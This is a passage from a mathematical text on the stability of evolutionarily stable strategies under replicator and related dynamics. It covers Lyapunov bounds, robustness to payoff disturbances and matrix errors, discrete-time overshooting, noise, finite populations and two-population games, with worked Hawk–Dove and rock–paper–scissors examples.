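For an interior ESS a floor always exists, because the inequality for individual shares keeps each of them away from zero. No single floor works for all starting states, because a strategy that begins with a share of one in a million needs time to grow back, however large *c* is.

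In Hawk–Dove with 10 percent Hawks at the start, *m* = 0.1 and the distance is at most $0.715\,e^{-t/20}$. At time 10 this bound is 0.43, while the true distance is 0.006. Recomputing the bound once the rare strategy has recovered makes it tighter. At time 4 the share of Hawks is 41 percent, and a bound computed from that point is 0.037 at time 10.

Close to the equilibrium, *H* is about half of $\sum z_i^2/p_i$. This doubles the guaranteed rate, so the distance shrinks at a long-run rate of at least $c\,p_{\min}$, where $p_{\min}$ is the smallest equilibrium share. Hines's lemma gives the same bound, because putting the constant *c* into the last step of its proof shows that every tangent eigenvalue has real part at most $-c\,p_{\min}$.

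| Game | $c\,p_{\min}$ | Rate from the eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk–Dove | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rock–paper–scissors, win 2, loss 1 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Worked example, α = −1 | 0.025 | 0.486 |

The bound from *H* is exact in the first two games, where all strategies are equally common and the pull back to equilibrium is equally strong in every direction. In the worked example it is about twenty times too low. It is calculated for a displacement that stays in the weakest direction and involves the rarest strategy, but the population rotates through all directions and spends little time in the weakest one. The eigenvalues average over the whole turn and give the correct long-run rate. The bound is still useful because it holds from the start and for large displacements, where the linear approximation fails.

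### Payoffs that stay disturbed

Real payoffs vary with weather, prices or the season, so a population may never settle. Suppose strategy *i* earns $(Ax)_i+d_i(t)$, where *d*(*t*) is any disturbance. Only payoff differences between strategies matter, so |*d*| stands for the length of *d* after subtracting its average entry from each entry.

For any payoff vector π(*t*) whatever, the replicator equation gives $\dot H=(x-p)'\pi(t)$. In the terms of control theory, it is a *lossless* system, one in which a stored quantity changes only by what flows in and out. *Passivity Analysis of Replicator Dynamics and its Variations* (2018) proves this property for the map from payoffs to the distance from equilibrium. So any loss of *H* must come from the game. At an interior ESS, setting π = *Ax* + *d* yields

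$$\dot H=z'Az+z'd\;\le\;-c\,|z|^2+|z|\,|d| .$$

*H* therefore falls whenever the distance from equilibrium exceeds |*d*|/*c*. Averaging the inequality over a long time removes $\dot H$, since *H* can't fall below zero, and shows that the long-run root-mean-square distance from *p* is at most the root-mean-square of |*d*| divided by *c*. Imhof derives a bound of the same form for random shocks, which the next section covers.

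The distance at a particular moment can be larger than |*d*|/*c*, because *H* and distance rank states differently. Let *D* be the largest value of |*d*(*t*)| and draw a ball of radius *D*/*c* around *p*. If the ball stays clear of the boundary, *H* has a finite maximum *h* on it. Outside the ball *H* falls, so the population eventually enters the set of states with *H* no larger than *h*, give or take an arbitrarily small margin, and never leaves it. No share in this set is close to zero, so every strategy survives. The distance from *p* to the nearest side of the simplex is $p_{\min}\sqrt{n/(n-1)}$, and the condition for survival is

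$$D<c\,p_{\min}\sqrt{\frac{n}{n-1}} .$$

(Imhof uses *n*/(*n* − 1) without the square root when he asks whether such a ball stays inside the simplex. That is too generous. For the half-and-half state it would allow a radius of almost 1, although the corners are only 0.71 away.)

In Hawk–Dove the condition is *D* < 0.707, and it can't be improved. Giving Hawks a permanent bonus of δ makes |*d*| equal to δ/√2 and moves the equilibrium share of Hawks to (1 + δ)/2. Doves therefore die out when δ reaches 1, which is when |*d*| reaches 0.707.

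Control theorists prefer a bound that covers the approach and the final error together, which they call input-to-state stability. One follows from the same inequality. Since $|z||d|\le\tfrac12c|z|^2+|d|^2/(2c)$, a population whose shares stay above a floor *m* satisfies

$$|x(t)-p|\;\le\;\sqrt{H(x(0))}\;e^{-cmt/4}+\frac{D}{c\sqrt m}.$$

The first term depends on the starting state and dies out. The second depends only on the disturbance.

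A solver's rounding errors are a different kind of disturbance because they can push the shares off the simplex, where they no longer sum to one. Obando, Poveda and Quijano (2016), in *Replicator dynamics under perturbations and time delays*, use Lyapunov theory to show that the replicator equation is robust to such errors. The extra eigenvalue of the Jacobian is minus the average payoff, so errors in the sum of the shares die out only if that average is positive. If it is negative, one can add a constant to every payoff before running the solver.

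### Why the bound can be far too large

In the worked example at α = −1, a disturbance of length 0.01 gives a bound |*d*|/*c* of 0.01/0.131, or 0.076, but a constant disturbance of that length moves the equilibrium by at most 0.004.

A constant disturbance *d* moves the rest point to the displacement *z* from equilibrium at which *Az* + *d* has equal entries. In this game, subtracting the average entry from *Az* leaves a vector at least 2.51 times as long as *z* for every tangent vector *z*, so |*z*| is at most 0.01/2.51. Most of this factor comes from the cyclic part of the payoffs, which cancels from $z'Az$ and so contributes nothing to *c*. The cyclic part limits how far the rest point moves because a displacement in one direction creates large payoff differences in another, and a constant disturbance can balance them only if the displacement is small.

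A disturbance that turns with the population avoids this obstacle. In rock–paper–scissors with a win worth 2 and a loss costing 1, *c* is ½, while *A* lengthens every tangent vector by √7 ≈ 2.65. A constant disturbance of 0.01 shifts the equilibrium by 0.0038. If the disturbance instead always points along the current displacement, so that it favours whichever strategies are already too common, then

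$$\dot H=|z|\,\big(0.01-\tfrac12|z|\big).$$

Equality holds here because the attraction is equally strong in every direction. *H* rises while the distance is below 0.02 and falls when it is above, so the population ends up circling at a distance of about 0.02, which equals |*d*|/*c*. A bound that covers arbitrary disturbances therefore can't be smaller than this.

In the worked example, even a rotating disturbance has a much smaller effect, because the population passes through strong directions as well as the weak one.

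| Disturbance of length 0.01, α = −1 | Distance from equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Constant, in the worst direction | 0.004 |
| Oscillating once every 6.9 units of time, like the population itself | at most 0.007 |
| Any, long-run root mean square guaranteed by *H* | 0.076 |
| Any, at every late moment, guaranteed by *H* | 0.11 |

The linear approximation gives the figure for the oscillating disturbance. The survival condition gives a bound of 0.030 here, so *H* guarantees that no strategy dies out as long as |*d*| stays below 0.030.

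### Errors in the payoff matrix

Payoffs in an applied model are estimates. Suppose the true matrix is *A* + *E*, and let *p* + *z* be the true equilibrium. All strategies earn the same there, so $z'(A+E)(p+z)=0$. The term $z'Ap$ is zero because *p* is an interior equilibrium of *A*, which leaves

$$-z'Az=z'Ep+z'Ez .$$

The left side is at least *c*|*z*|². Let |*Ep*| be the length of *Ep* after subtracting its average entry, and let ‖*E*‖ be the largest factor by which *E* lengthens a tangent vector, measured in the same way. The right side is at most $|z||Ep|+\|E\||z|^2$. So if ‖*E*‖ is less than *c*,

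$$|z|\le\frac{|Ep|}{c-\|E\|}.$$

The quadratic form of the true matrix satisfies $z'(A+E)z\le-(c-\|E\|)|z|^2$, so the equilibrium remains an ESS as long as $\|E\|<c$ and it stays in the interior. If it leaves the simplex while $\|E\|<c$, the quadratic form is still negative, and by the earlier global argument the population converges to an ESS on the boundary.

In Hawk–Dove, suppose Hawks earn 0.1 more against every opponent. Then *Ep* = (0.1, 0), which has length 0.071 after subtracting the average, and ‖*E*‖ is zero because the bonus doesn't depend on the opponent. The bound is therefore 0.071. Equal payoffs now require 1.1 − 2*h* = 0, so the share of Hawks is 0.55. The state has moved by (0.05, −0.05), whose length is exactly equal to the bound.

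The bound is also exact when the error depends on the opponent. If the cost of an injury is 3.2 instead of 4, a Hawk loses 0.6 against another Hawk instead of 1. Then ‖*E*‖ = 0.2 and |*Ep*| = 0.141, so the bound is 0.141/0.8 = 0.177. The true share of Hawks rises from 0.5 to 2/3.2 = 0.625, which moves the equilibrium by √2 × 0.125 = 0.177, exactly the bound. The equilibrium reaches the all-Hawk corner when the cost falls to 2, where ‖*E*‖ is only ½, so the interior condition fails well before the condition on ‖*E*‖.

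Changing α from −1 to −0.9 in the worked example gives |*Ep*| = 0.024 and ‖*E*‖ = 0.067, which is half of *c*. The bound on how far the equilibrium moves is then 0.37, but it actually moves by 0.005. Replacing *c* in the denominator with 2.51, the factor that governed constant disturbances, gives a valid bound of 0.010. That factor should be used to bound the equilibrium's location, but *c* is needed to determine whether it remains an ESS. The threshold ‖*E*‖ < *c* can't be raised in general, because adding 0.1315 to every strategy's payoff against itself makes ‖*E*‖ equal to *c*, to four decimal places, and is just enough to stop the equilibrium from being an ESS.

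Strict pure equilibria are easier to analyze. If strategy *k* earns at least *g* more against itself than any rival earns against it, then errors smaller than *g*/2 in each payoff leave it a strict equilibrium in exactly the same place. *State-Robust Nash Predictions In Population Games* (2026) proves the corresponding result for continuous payoff functions. It also introduces a different requirement, that an equilibrium remain a best reply when the population state is slightly misjudged. The Hawk–Dove mixture fails this requirement, because if Hawks are at 51 percent, only Dove is a best reply. The mixture attracts for the same reason, since whichever strategy is below its equilibrium share earns more.

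### Stable states that are not ESSs

When an equilibrium passes the Jacobian test without being an ESS, *c* is zero or negative and *H* can't provide a bound. The Jacobian supplies another Lyapunov function. Let *w* list the first *n* − 1 entries of *z* and let $M=\hat QD$ be the reduced Jacobian, so that $\dot w\approx Mw$. Solve the linear equations

$$M'P+PM=-I$$

for a symmetric matrix *P*. If all eigenvalues of *M* have negative real parts, there is a unique solution and it is positive definite. The function $V=w'Pw$ then satisfies $\dot V=-|w|^2$ plus terms of third and higher order, so it falls everywhere close to the equilibrium.

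For three strategies with complex eigenvalues there is a shortcut. Write $m_{ij}$ for the entries of *M* and put

$$V=m_{21}w_1^2+(m_{22}-m_{11})\,w_1w_2-m_{12}w_2^2 ,$$

changing the overall sign if *V* comes out negative. This is the determinant of the matrix with columns *w* and *Mw*. Along the linear equation it changes at exactly the rate $\dot V=(\operatorname{trace}M)\,V$. Its level curves are ellipses that follow the shape of the spiral.

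In the worked example at α = 2, the formula gives a multiple of

$$V=957\,z_1^2+1121\,z_1z_2+754\,z_2^2,\qquad \dot V\approx-\tfrac{9}{34}V .$$

*V* halves about every 2.6 units of time and the distance every 5.2, as the eigenvalues require. The ellipses are 1.33 times as long as they are wide. In the linear approximation this makes the constant in Sandholm's bound explicit:

$$|z(t)|\le1.33\,e^{-0.132t}\,|z(0)|.$$

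For a payoff disturbance, *V* replaces *H*. At α = 2, a small disturbance of length |*d*| leaves the population within about 3.6|*d*| of the equilibrium. The same method applies to an ESS and can give a tighter bound than *H*. At α = −1, for a disturbance of 0.01, it gives a bound of 0.012 instead of 0.11, because the ellipses account for the rotation, which *c* does not include. The bounds from *V* hold only for small disturbances.

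How small the disturbance must be depends on the higher-order terms. At α = 2, a crude estimate of these terms shows that *V* falls at every state within 0.016 of the equilibrium. Zeeman's Lyapunov function shows that the population returns from every interior state, so a quadratic function may prove convergence from only a tiny part of the basin of attraction.

Zeeman's game with two attractors shows why some caution is appropriate all the same. At its even mixture, the shortcut gives

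$$V=19z_1^2+40z_1z_2+22z_2^2 ,$$

and the ellipses are about 5.5 times as long as they are wide. A small excess of strategies 1 and 2, with strategy 3 correspondingly rarer, grows to about 2.3 times its original size before it starts to shrink. Here a disturbance that looks harmless can carry the population much closer to the edge of the basin than it began. *H* gives no warning of this, because it can rise near an equilibrium that isn't an ESS.

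With more strategies, exact basins are rarely available. *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (2026) notes that formulas for them are often intractable in high dimensions and that their size can be estimated numerically instead. This is usually done by starting the equation from many random states and counting how many reach each attractor. The count estimates a basin's size, but not how close its edge comes to the equilibrium. In the game where strategies 2 and 3 help each other, an invasion of just over 10 percent can succeed, but few random starting states would be that close to strategy 1.

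## Discrete time, other adjustment rules and random noise

The stability results so far all concern one differential equation, the replicator dynamic. Real populations may reproduce in seasons, change strategy by other rules or be subject to random noise, and each of these changes the equation. A regular ESS remains stable under most other adjustment rules, but discrete generations can make it unstable.

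### Discrete generations

Taylor and Jonker also considered a population whose members all reproduce at the same moment. Here $(Ax)_i$ is the number of individuals that each user of strategy *i* adds per generation. Someone who dies without offspring adds −1, so no payoff can be lower than that. The shares in the next generation are

$$x_i^{\text{new}}=x_i\,\frac{1+(Ax)_i}{1+x'Ax}.$$

The change in $x_i$ is the right-hand side of the replicator equation divided by $1+x'Ax$. At an equilibrium the right-hand side is zero, so only its own derivative matters, and a small displacement *z* becomes $z+Jz/(1+v)$ after one generation. A tangent eigenvalue λ of the continuous equation therefore turns into $1+\lambda/(1+v)$, where *v* is the equilibrium payoff. Displacements now shrink if this number has modulus below one, which means

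$$\frac{1}{1+v}<\frac{-2\operatorname{Re}\lambda}{|\lambda|^2}.$$

A negative real part is no longer enough, because a population that takes large steps can overshoot.

This never happens at a mixed ESS with two strategies, because nobody can have fewer than zero offspring, which keeps $1+\lambda/(1+v)$ between 0 and 1. In Hawk–Dove, $\lambda = -\tfrac12$ and $v = \tfrac12$, so the distance from equilibrium shrinks by a third in each generation.

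With three strategies an ESS can be unstable. Taylor and Jonker's example is rock–paper–scissors with a small cost ε for a draw:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}-\varepsilon&1&-1\\-1&-\varepsilon&1\\1&-1&-\varepsilon\end{pmatrix}.$$

The even mixture is a regular ESS for every ε > 0. Its tangent eigenvalues are $-\varepsilon/3\pm i/\sqrt3$ and its payoff is −ε/3. Substituting these into the condition gives

$$\frac{\varepsilon^2+3}{9}<\frac{2\varepsilon}{3}\Big(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{3}\Big),\qquad\text{or}\qquad(\varepsilon-1)^2<0 ,$$

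which is impossible. At ε = ½, small displacements grow by about 6 percent per generation.

At ε = 1 the modulus is exactly one, and we can calculate the population's path. A player then has two offspring after a win and none after a draw or a loss, so shares (*a*, *b*, *c*) become proportional to (*ab*, *bc*, *ca*) in the next generation. One generation later they are proportional to $(ab^2c,\,abc^2,\,a^2bc)$, which is (*b*, *c*, *a*) after dividing by *abc*. The shares therefore rotate one place every two generations, and the population returns to its starting point after six.

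The result also depends on how many offspring individuals have for reasons unrelated to the game. Adding a constant *k* to every payoff leaves the continuous equation unchanged, but it increases 1 + *v*, which makes each discrete step smaller. The even mixture attracts nearby states if $k>(1-\varepsilon)^2/(2\varepsilon)$. At ε = ½, any *k* above a quarter of an offspring per individual is enough.

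### Step sizes in a simulation

The simplest way to simulate the replicator equation, Euler's method, causes the same problem. It repeatedly adds η times the right-hand side to the current state. Each tangent eigenvalue becomes 1 + ηλ, so the simulated equilibrium is stable only if

$$\eta<\frac{-2\operatorname{Re}\lambda}{|\lambda|^2}$$

for every tangent eigenvalue. Near the equilibrium, a discrete generation acts like an Euler step of size 1/(1 + *v*), which in the worked example is (36 − α)/121.

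| α | Largest stable Euler step | Step equivalent to one generation | Stable in discrete generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.91 | 0.31 | yes |
| 0 | 0.65 | 0.30 | yes |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.29 | yes |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.28 | no |
| 2.9 | 0.02 | 0.27 | no |

The interior equilibrium is stable in discrete generations for α between −1 (the lowest payoff the model allows) and about 1.67, whereas under the continuous equation it is stable for any α up to 3. At α = 2 in discrete generations, each turn around the equilibrium takes about 20 generations and increases the displacement by about a quarter.

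For the same value of α, an Euler simulation with η = 0.25 spirals outwards, even with 23 steps per turn, while the true solution spirals inwards. Halving the step size would reveal the error. The fourth-order Runge–Kutta method is far more accurate, but it errs inwards. At α = 3, where the true orbits are closed, a step of 0.5 shrinks small orbits by about 0.2 percent per turn.

Computer scientists use a similar discrete rule, multiplicative weights, as a learning algorithm. It multiplies each share by $e^{\eta(Ax)_i}$, then rescales the shares to sum to one. *Evolutionary stability implies asymptotic stability under multiplicative weights* (2016) extends the convergence theorem to this rule. The step η must be small enough, because near an interior equilibrium the rule has the same linear approximation as Euler's method.

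For an interior ESS, relative entropy gives an explicit limit on the step. In one step, *H* changes by

$$-\eta\,p'Ax+\log\sum_j x_je^{\eta(Ax)_j}\;\le\;\eta\,z'Az+\tfrac18\eta^2R^2 ,$$

where *R* is the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs in state *x*. The inequality is Hoeffding's lemma, a standard bound on the average of an exponential. Payoffs are all equal at *p*, so *R* is at most $\sqrt2\,s|z|$, where *s* is the largest factor by which *A* lengthens a tangent vector (after subtracting the average entry). *H* therefore falls at every step if η < 4*c*/*s*², and the population converges from every interior state. In rock–paper–scissors with a win worth 2 and a loss costing 1, this guarantees convergence for η below 2/7. Linearisation shows that the equilibrium is locally stable up to 3/7.

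Delays can also cause overshooting. Alboszta and Miękisz study two-strategy games with a mixed ESS in *Stability of evolutionarily stable strategies in discrete replicator dynamics with time delay*. If players imitate according to payoffs from some time ago, the ESS is stable for short delays, but the population oscillates around it when the delay is long. If the delay is instead between playing the game and the birth of offspring, the ESS is stable for any delay. In continuous time, when Hawk–Dove players react to payoffs that are τ units old, a small deviation d from equilibrium follows $\dot d(t)\approx-\tfrac12d(t-\tau)$, so the equilibrium is stable exactly when τ < π.

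### Other kinds of imitation

Economists can derive the replicator equation by letting each person occasionally observe a randomly chosen member of the population and, if that member earns more, copy their strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. Other imitation rules give

$$\dot x_i=x_iG_i(x),$$

where strategies with higher payoffs have higher growth rates $G_i$, though not necessarily in proportion. Cressman showed in 1997 that near an interior equilibrium all smooth rules of this kind look like the replicator dynamic up to a constant factor.

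The reason is simple when there are at least three strategies and no displacement leaves all their payoffs equal. For two strategies *i* and *j*, let $u_{ij}(z)=(Az)_i-(Az)_j$ be the payoff difference that a displacement *z* creates. The difference in growth rates, to first order, is also a linear function of *z*, and it must be positive whenever $u_{ij}(z)$ is. Two linear functions can agree in sign this way only if one is a multiple of the other, so the growth difference is $k_{ij}u_{ij}$ with $k_{ij}\ge0$. For any third strategy *l*, the growth differences must add up:

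$$k_{ij}u_{ij}+k_{jl}u_{jl}=k_{il}(u_{ij}+u_{jl}).$$

Since $u_{ij}$ and $u_{jl}$ are linearly independent, all three factors are equal.

The tangent eigenvalues of such a rule are those of the replicator dynamic multiplied by a common factor *k*. If *k* is positive, the Jacobian test gives the same result for every imitation rule. The transversal eigenvalues at a boundary equilibrium also keep their signs, because strategies that earn less than the average there have negative growth rates. In the worked example, the interior equilibrium is therefore stable for α < 3 and unstable for α > 3 under all these rules.

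If *k* is zero, as when growth depends on the cube of a payoff difference, linearisation cannot determine stability. Smoothness also matters. *Stability of Evolutionary Dynamics on Time Scales* (2012) cites an argument by Friedman that an interior ESS can be unstable even if better strategies always grow faster.

### Rules that don't rely on imitation

A person who imitates can't adopt a strategy that nobody uses. Other rules let people evaluate strategies directly. Write $F_i=(Ax)_i$ for the payoff to strategy *i*, $\bar F$ for the population average, and $[d]_+$ for *d* if it is positive and zero otherwise. The main examples are:

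| Rule | How people switch | Function that falls when $z'Az<0$ |
|---|---|---|
| Smith | Compare a random strategy with their own | $\tfrac12\sum_{i,j}x_i[F_j-F_i]_+^2$ |
| Brown–von Neumann–Nash | Compare a random strategy with the population average | $\tfrac12\sum_j[F_j-\bar F]_+^2$ |
| Best response | Switch to a strategy that is currently best | $\max_jF_j-\bar F$ |

These functions measure how much people could still gain by switching, which is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. They don't contain *p*, whereas relative entropy depends on *p* but not on payoffs.

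The best response rule is the easiest to analyse. While people are switching to strategy *b*, the state follows $\dot x=b-x$, and the function $W=(b-x)'Ax$ changes at the rate

$$\dot W=-W+(b-x)'A(b-x).$$

For an interior ESS, the last term is negative and doesn't approach zero, because *b* is a corner or at least on the boundary, while *x* is close to *p*. Hofbauer, in *From Nash and Brown to Maynard Smith*, concludes that the population reaches the equilibrium in finite time. In Hawk–Dove, a population with 10 percent Hawks reaches it after log 1.8 ≈ 0.59 units of time. If people switch in discrete steps, they overshoot here too. *Periodic attractor in the discrete time best-response dynamics* (2019) proves that every population in rock–paper–scissors then ends up on one of finitely many periodic cycles.

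In 2010 Sandholm proved that any regular ESS is asymptotically stable under the best response dynamic and under broad classes of rules that include the other two. Most of the proof deals with an ESS that leaves some strategies unused. Near such a state, the functions in the table are guaranteed to fall only if nobody uses these strategies. Sandholm adds to each function a constant times the total share of the population using these strategies. That share falls because those players earn strictly less than everyone else, and if the constant is large enough, its fall outweighs any rise in the original function.

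In *Gains in evolutionary dynamics*, Zusai (2018) interprets all three functions as the average gain people can still expect from switching strategies, after deducting the cost of switching. This cost is random, and only some strategies may be available. Without the deduction, a small payoff change that made some undecided people switch would suddenly add their entire payoff improvement to the total, which could then rise.

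The replicator dynamic doesn't fit this scheme because the chance of copying a strategy depends on how many people already use it. A strategy that is already too common is copied more often simply because it is common. As a result, in standard rock–paper–scissors the population cycles forever under the replicator dynamic but converges to the even mixture under all three rules in the table.

A rule that favours better strategies doesn't guarantee convergence, however. Sandholm describes one in which people switch only to strategies that earn more than average, but seldom choose a strategy if the one it beats is doing well. Under this rule, the population can cycle forever in rock–paper–scissors games with an interior ESS.

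### Where the rules disagree

An equilibrium that passes the Jacobian test without being an ESS may be stable under one adjustment rule and unstable under another. Suppose a population follows the best response rule near the interior equilibrium of the worked example at α = 2, with strategies 1 and 3 tied for best and strategy 2 earning less by a small amount *L*.

1. People switch to strategy 1. Strategy 2 gains 3 per unit of time on strategy 1 and catches up after *L*/3, by which time strategy 3 is *L*/3 behind.
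2. People switch to strategy 2. Strategy 3 gains 2 on it and catches up after *L*/6, leaving strategy 1 behind by *L*/6.
3. People switch to strategy 3. Strategy 1 gains 2 on it and catches up after *L*/12, leaving strategy 2 behind by *L*/4.

The gap shrinks to a quarter of its size on each lap, so the population converges. For other values of α between 1 and 4, the factor is (α − 1)/(8 − 2α), which is below one exactly when α < 3. The best response rule and the replicator dynamic agree here.

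This contradicts Zusai's theorem that a mixed equilibrium *p* is unstable if $d'Ad>0$ for some direction *d* in which people indifferent at *p* could move the population. At α = 2, the direction from *p* towards strategy 3 gives $d'Ad=7/34$, but the equilibrium attracts. The theorem fails here because once the population has moved slightly in that direction, strategy 1 is the only best reply and people no longer switch to strategy 3.

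The best response rule and the replicator dynamic lead to different outcomes in Zeeman's game with two attractors. If strategy 1 is slightly more common than in the even mixture and the other two are equally rare, strategy 1 is the best reply. As the population moves towards strategy 1, that strategy's payoff advantage grows, because it earns more against itself than the others earn against it. The best response rule therefore takes the population to strategy 1 alone, however small the initial displacement, while the replicator dynamic returns it to the mixture.

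In *Basins of Attraction*, Golman and Page (2009) construct three-strategy games in which the basins of attraction under the two rules have almost no overlap. With two strategies, the basins are the same for a wide range of rules.

### ESSs that are not regular

Sandholm's theorem requires a regular ESS, and his 2010 paper leaves open whether it extends to every ESS. The theorem does extend to every ESS when there are only two strategies. Hofbauer reports a 1995 result that an ESS on the boundary is locally stable under the best response rule when a matrix gives the payoffs. Zusai's extension relaxes the condition on the strategies in use but still requires every unused strategy to earn strictly less. With three or more strategies, none of these results covers the pairwise comparison and excess payoff rules when an unused strategy earns as much as those in use.

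### Mutation and mistakes

Suppose each member of the population switches at a rate μ to a strategy drawn at random from all *n*. The replicator equation becomes

$$\dot x_i=x_i\big[(Ax)_i-x'Ax\big]+\mu\Big(\frac1n-x_i\Big),$$

the equation with immigrants that served earlier to prove that an equilibrium exists. At a strict pure equilibrium, a rival that earns *g* less than the residents settles at a share of about μ/(*ng*), where its inflow balances its losses. A tie makes the effect much larger. In the earlier game where strategy 2 earns ε less than strategy 1 when it is rare, its share *y* settles where $y(y+\varepsilon)$ is approximately μ/2. With μ/2 = 0.0001, *y* is about 0.1 percent if ε = 0.1, but 1 percent if ε = 0.

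At an interior equilibrium with a nonsingular Jacobian, mutation shifts the equilibrium by about $-\mu J^{-1}(u-p)$, where *u* is the even mixture. In the worked example at α = −1, mutation moves people from strategy 1 to strategies 2 and 3. But with μ = 0.01, the share of strategy 2 falls by 0.23 percentage points, while the share of strategy 3 rises by 0.20 and the share of strategy 1 by 0.03. This happens because the extra users of strategy 3 raise the payoff to strategy 1 and reduce the relative payoff to strategy 2.

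Mutation also subtracts μ from the real part of every tangent eigenvalue, apart from a small correction because the equilibrium has moved. At α = 3.5 the real part without mutation is 0.07, so a mutation rate above roughly 0.07 stabilises the equilibrium. Below that rate the equilibrium still repels, but now the boundary repels too. If μ is small, the triangle contains no other rest points, so by the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem every trajectory that starts away from the equilibrium approaches a closed orbit. A small mutation rate therefore produces the lasting cycle that Taylor and Jonker expected and that Zeeman ruled out for the pure replicator equation.

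People can also make mistakes when they choose. In the logit dynamic, someone revising their strategy chooses *i* with a probability proportional to $e^{(Ax)_i/\theta}$, where θ is the noise level. At small θ they nearly always choose the best strategy. A rest point then satisfies

$$(Ax)_i-(Ax)_j=\theta\log\frac{x_i}{x_j},$$

which means that common strategies must earn more than rare ones. If injury costs 8 in Hawk–Dove, the ESS has 25 percent Hawks, and with θ = 0.1 the share rises to about 27.4 percent. At a strict pure equilibrium, a rival that earns *g* less has a share of about $e^{-g/\theta}$, which shrinks much faster with θ than μ/(*ng*) does with μ.

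According to Carvalho, for small enough θ there is exactly one such rest point near a regular ESS, and it attracts nearby states and tends to the ESS as θ goes to zero. For an interior ESS, Hofbauer proves that there is only one rest point at any noise level and that it attracts every state. Sandholm gives the linear approximation at a rest point as $QA/\theta-I$, where $Q$ is the matrix from the Jacobian test, evaluated at that point. Each tangent eigenvalue λ of $QA$ gives the logit dynamic an eigenvalue λ/θ − 1, so the rest point is stable if Re λ < θ for every such λ. The condition is the same for mutation at rate θ.

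### Random growth rates

Foster and Young introduced a replicator equation with continuous random shocks in 1990, and Fudenberg and Harris proposed the more widely used version in 1992. In their version the size $Z_i$ of each subpopulation grows according to

$$dZ_i=Z_i\big[(Ax)_i\,dt+\sigma_i\,dW_i\big],$$

where the $W_i$ are independent Brownian motions (continuous random walks) and $\sigma_i$ is the strength of the shocks that all users of strategy *i* share, such as a bad winter for one type.

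By Itô's formula, the logarithm of $Z_i$ grows on average at the rate $(Ax)_i-\tfrac12\sigma_i^2$, so volatility reduces long-run growth. Imhof points out that Defect can therefore die out in the Prisoner's Dilemma, even though it is a strict equilibrium. If defectors always earn 1 more than cooperators, Defect dies out when $\sigma_D^2-\sigma_C^2>2$.

An ESS that isn't regular is more vulnerable to random shocks, and *Time averages, recurrence and transience in the stochastic replicator dynamics* (2009) gives an example on the boundary that is not stable under them. When an unused strategy ties with a pure ESS, it can spread while rare if its volatility is even slightly smaller. The correction for volatility disappears under the Stratonovich interpretation, another convention for random differential equations, and every strict equilibrium is then stable.

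At an interior ESS the population never settles, because the shocks continue. Imhof's theorem limits how far it strays. With the same σ for all strategies, the expected rate of change of *H* is

$$z'Az+\tfrac12\sigma^2\Big(1-\sum_jx_j^2\Big)\;\le\;-c\,|z|^2+\kappa^2,\qquad \kappa^2=\tfrac12\sigma^2\Big(1-\frac1n\Big).$$

This resembles the inequality for disturbed payoffs, with the noise adding a constant. Averaging over a long time shows that the mean-square distance from *p* is at most κ²/*c*. In the long run, the population spends at most a fraction κ²/(*c*δ²) of its time more than δ away from *p*. The expected time to come within δ is at most $H(x)/(c\delta^2-\kappa^2)$ if the denominator is positive.

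For Hawk–Dove with σ = 0.2, the constants are *c* = 1 and κ² = 0.01, so the root-mean-square deviation of the Hawk share is at most 7 percentage points. The linear approximation gives the same figure. The bound on the time the Hawk share spends outside the range from 30 to 70 percent is much looser, at 12.5 percent, compared with about half a percent in the linear approximation. Starting from 10 percent Hawks, the population takes at most 7.3 units of time on average to enter that range.

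In the worked example with α = −1 and σ = 0.05, the bound on the root-mean-square distance is 0.080 and the linear approximation gives 0.023. As with payoff disturbances, *c* describes only the direction in which attraction is weakest.

In standard rock–paper–scissors, *c* and $z'Az$ are both zero, leaving only the positive noise term. *H* then rises on average at every interior state, so even weak noise drives the population outwards. *A stochastic variant of replicator dynamics in zero-sum games* (2023) finds a similar effect in zero-sum games between two populations. The populations circle a mixed equilibrium without noise, but noise makes their long-run averages concentrate on pure strategies.

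### Finite populations

In a finite population, individuals switch strategies one at a time and at random. Sandholm explains that as the population size *N* grows, the population's path over any fixed period comes arbitrarily close to a solution of the differential equation. Benaïm and Weibull showed in 2003 that the probability of a deviation larger than a given size over such a period falls exponentially with *N*.

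Suppose each Hawk–Dove player abandons its strategy at a rate of 2 minus the strategy's current payoff and copies a randomly chosen member of the population. The average change then follows the replicator equation exactly. Near the ESS, the share of Hawks in a population of *N* fluctuates with a variance of about 0.75/*N*, which gives a standard deviation of 8.7 percentage points with 100 members and 2.7 with 1,000.

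The guarantee covers only a fixed period. Without mutation, a strategy that has disappeared cannot return because nobody can copy it, so one of the two types eventually dies out. This happens even though the ESS attracts every interior state of the differential equation. For this rule, the expected time to extinction grows roughly like (9/8)$^N$, and Doves are much more likely to be lost. The expected time is on the order of 100,000 units with 100 members and about 10$^{51}$ units with 1,000.

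## Games whose players have different roles

Every game so far has had interchangeable players from a single population. Often the two sides of a contest differ, as when a buyer meets a seller, or an animal that holds a territory meets one that wants it. Each side then forms its own population, with its own strategies and payoffs. Because the populations are separate, no mixed equilibrium attracts nearby states under the replicator dynamic.

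Let *x* be the state of the first population, which has *n* strategies, and *y* the state of the second, which has *m*. The entry $a_{ij}$ is what strategy *i* of the first role earns against strategy *j* of the second, and $b_{ji}$ is what *j* earns in that encounter. The two-population replicator equation is

$$\dot x_i=x_i\big[(Ay)_i-x'Ay\big],\qquad \dot y_j=y_j\big[(Bx)_j-y'Bx\big].$$

Strategies compete for shares within their own population, but their payoffs depend only on the other population. Becoming more common therefore has no direct effect on a strategy's payoff. In a single population, that effect pulls the state back to an interior ESS, through the negative quadratic form $z'Az$.

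### Hawk–Dove between owners and intruders

Suppose Hawk–Dove contests always take place between the owner of a territory and an intruder, with the same payoffs as before for both. If *h* is the share of Hawks among owners and *k* the share among intruders, then

$$\dot h=h(1-h)(1-2k),\qquad \dot k=k(1-k)(1-2h).$$

If the two shares start equal, they stay equal and follow the one-population equation to one half. But any difference between them grows. Near one half, the deviations *d* and *e* of the two shares obey $\dot d\approx-\tfrac12e$ and $\dot e\approx-\tfrac12d$. Their sum shrinks like $e^{-t/2}$ and their difference grows like $e^{t/2}$, so the half-and-half state is a saddle, although it attracted every interior state of the single population.

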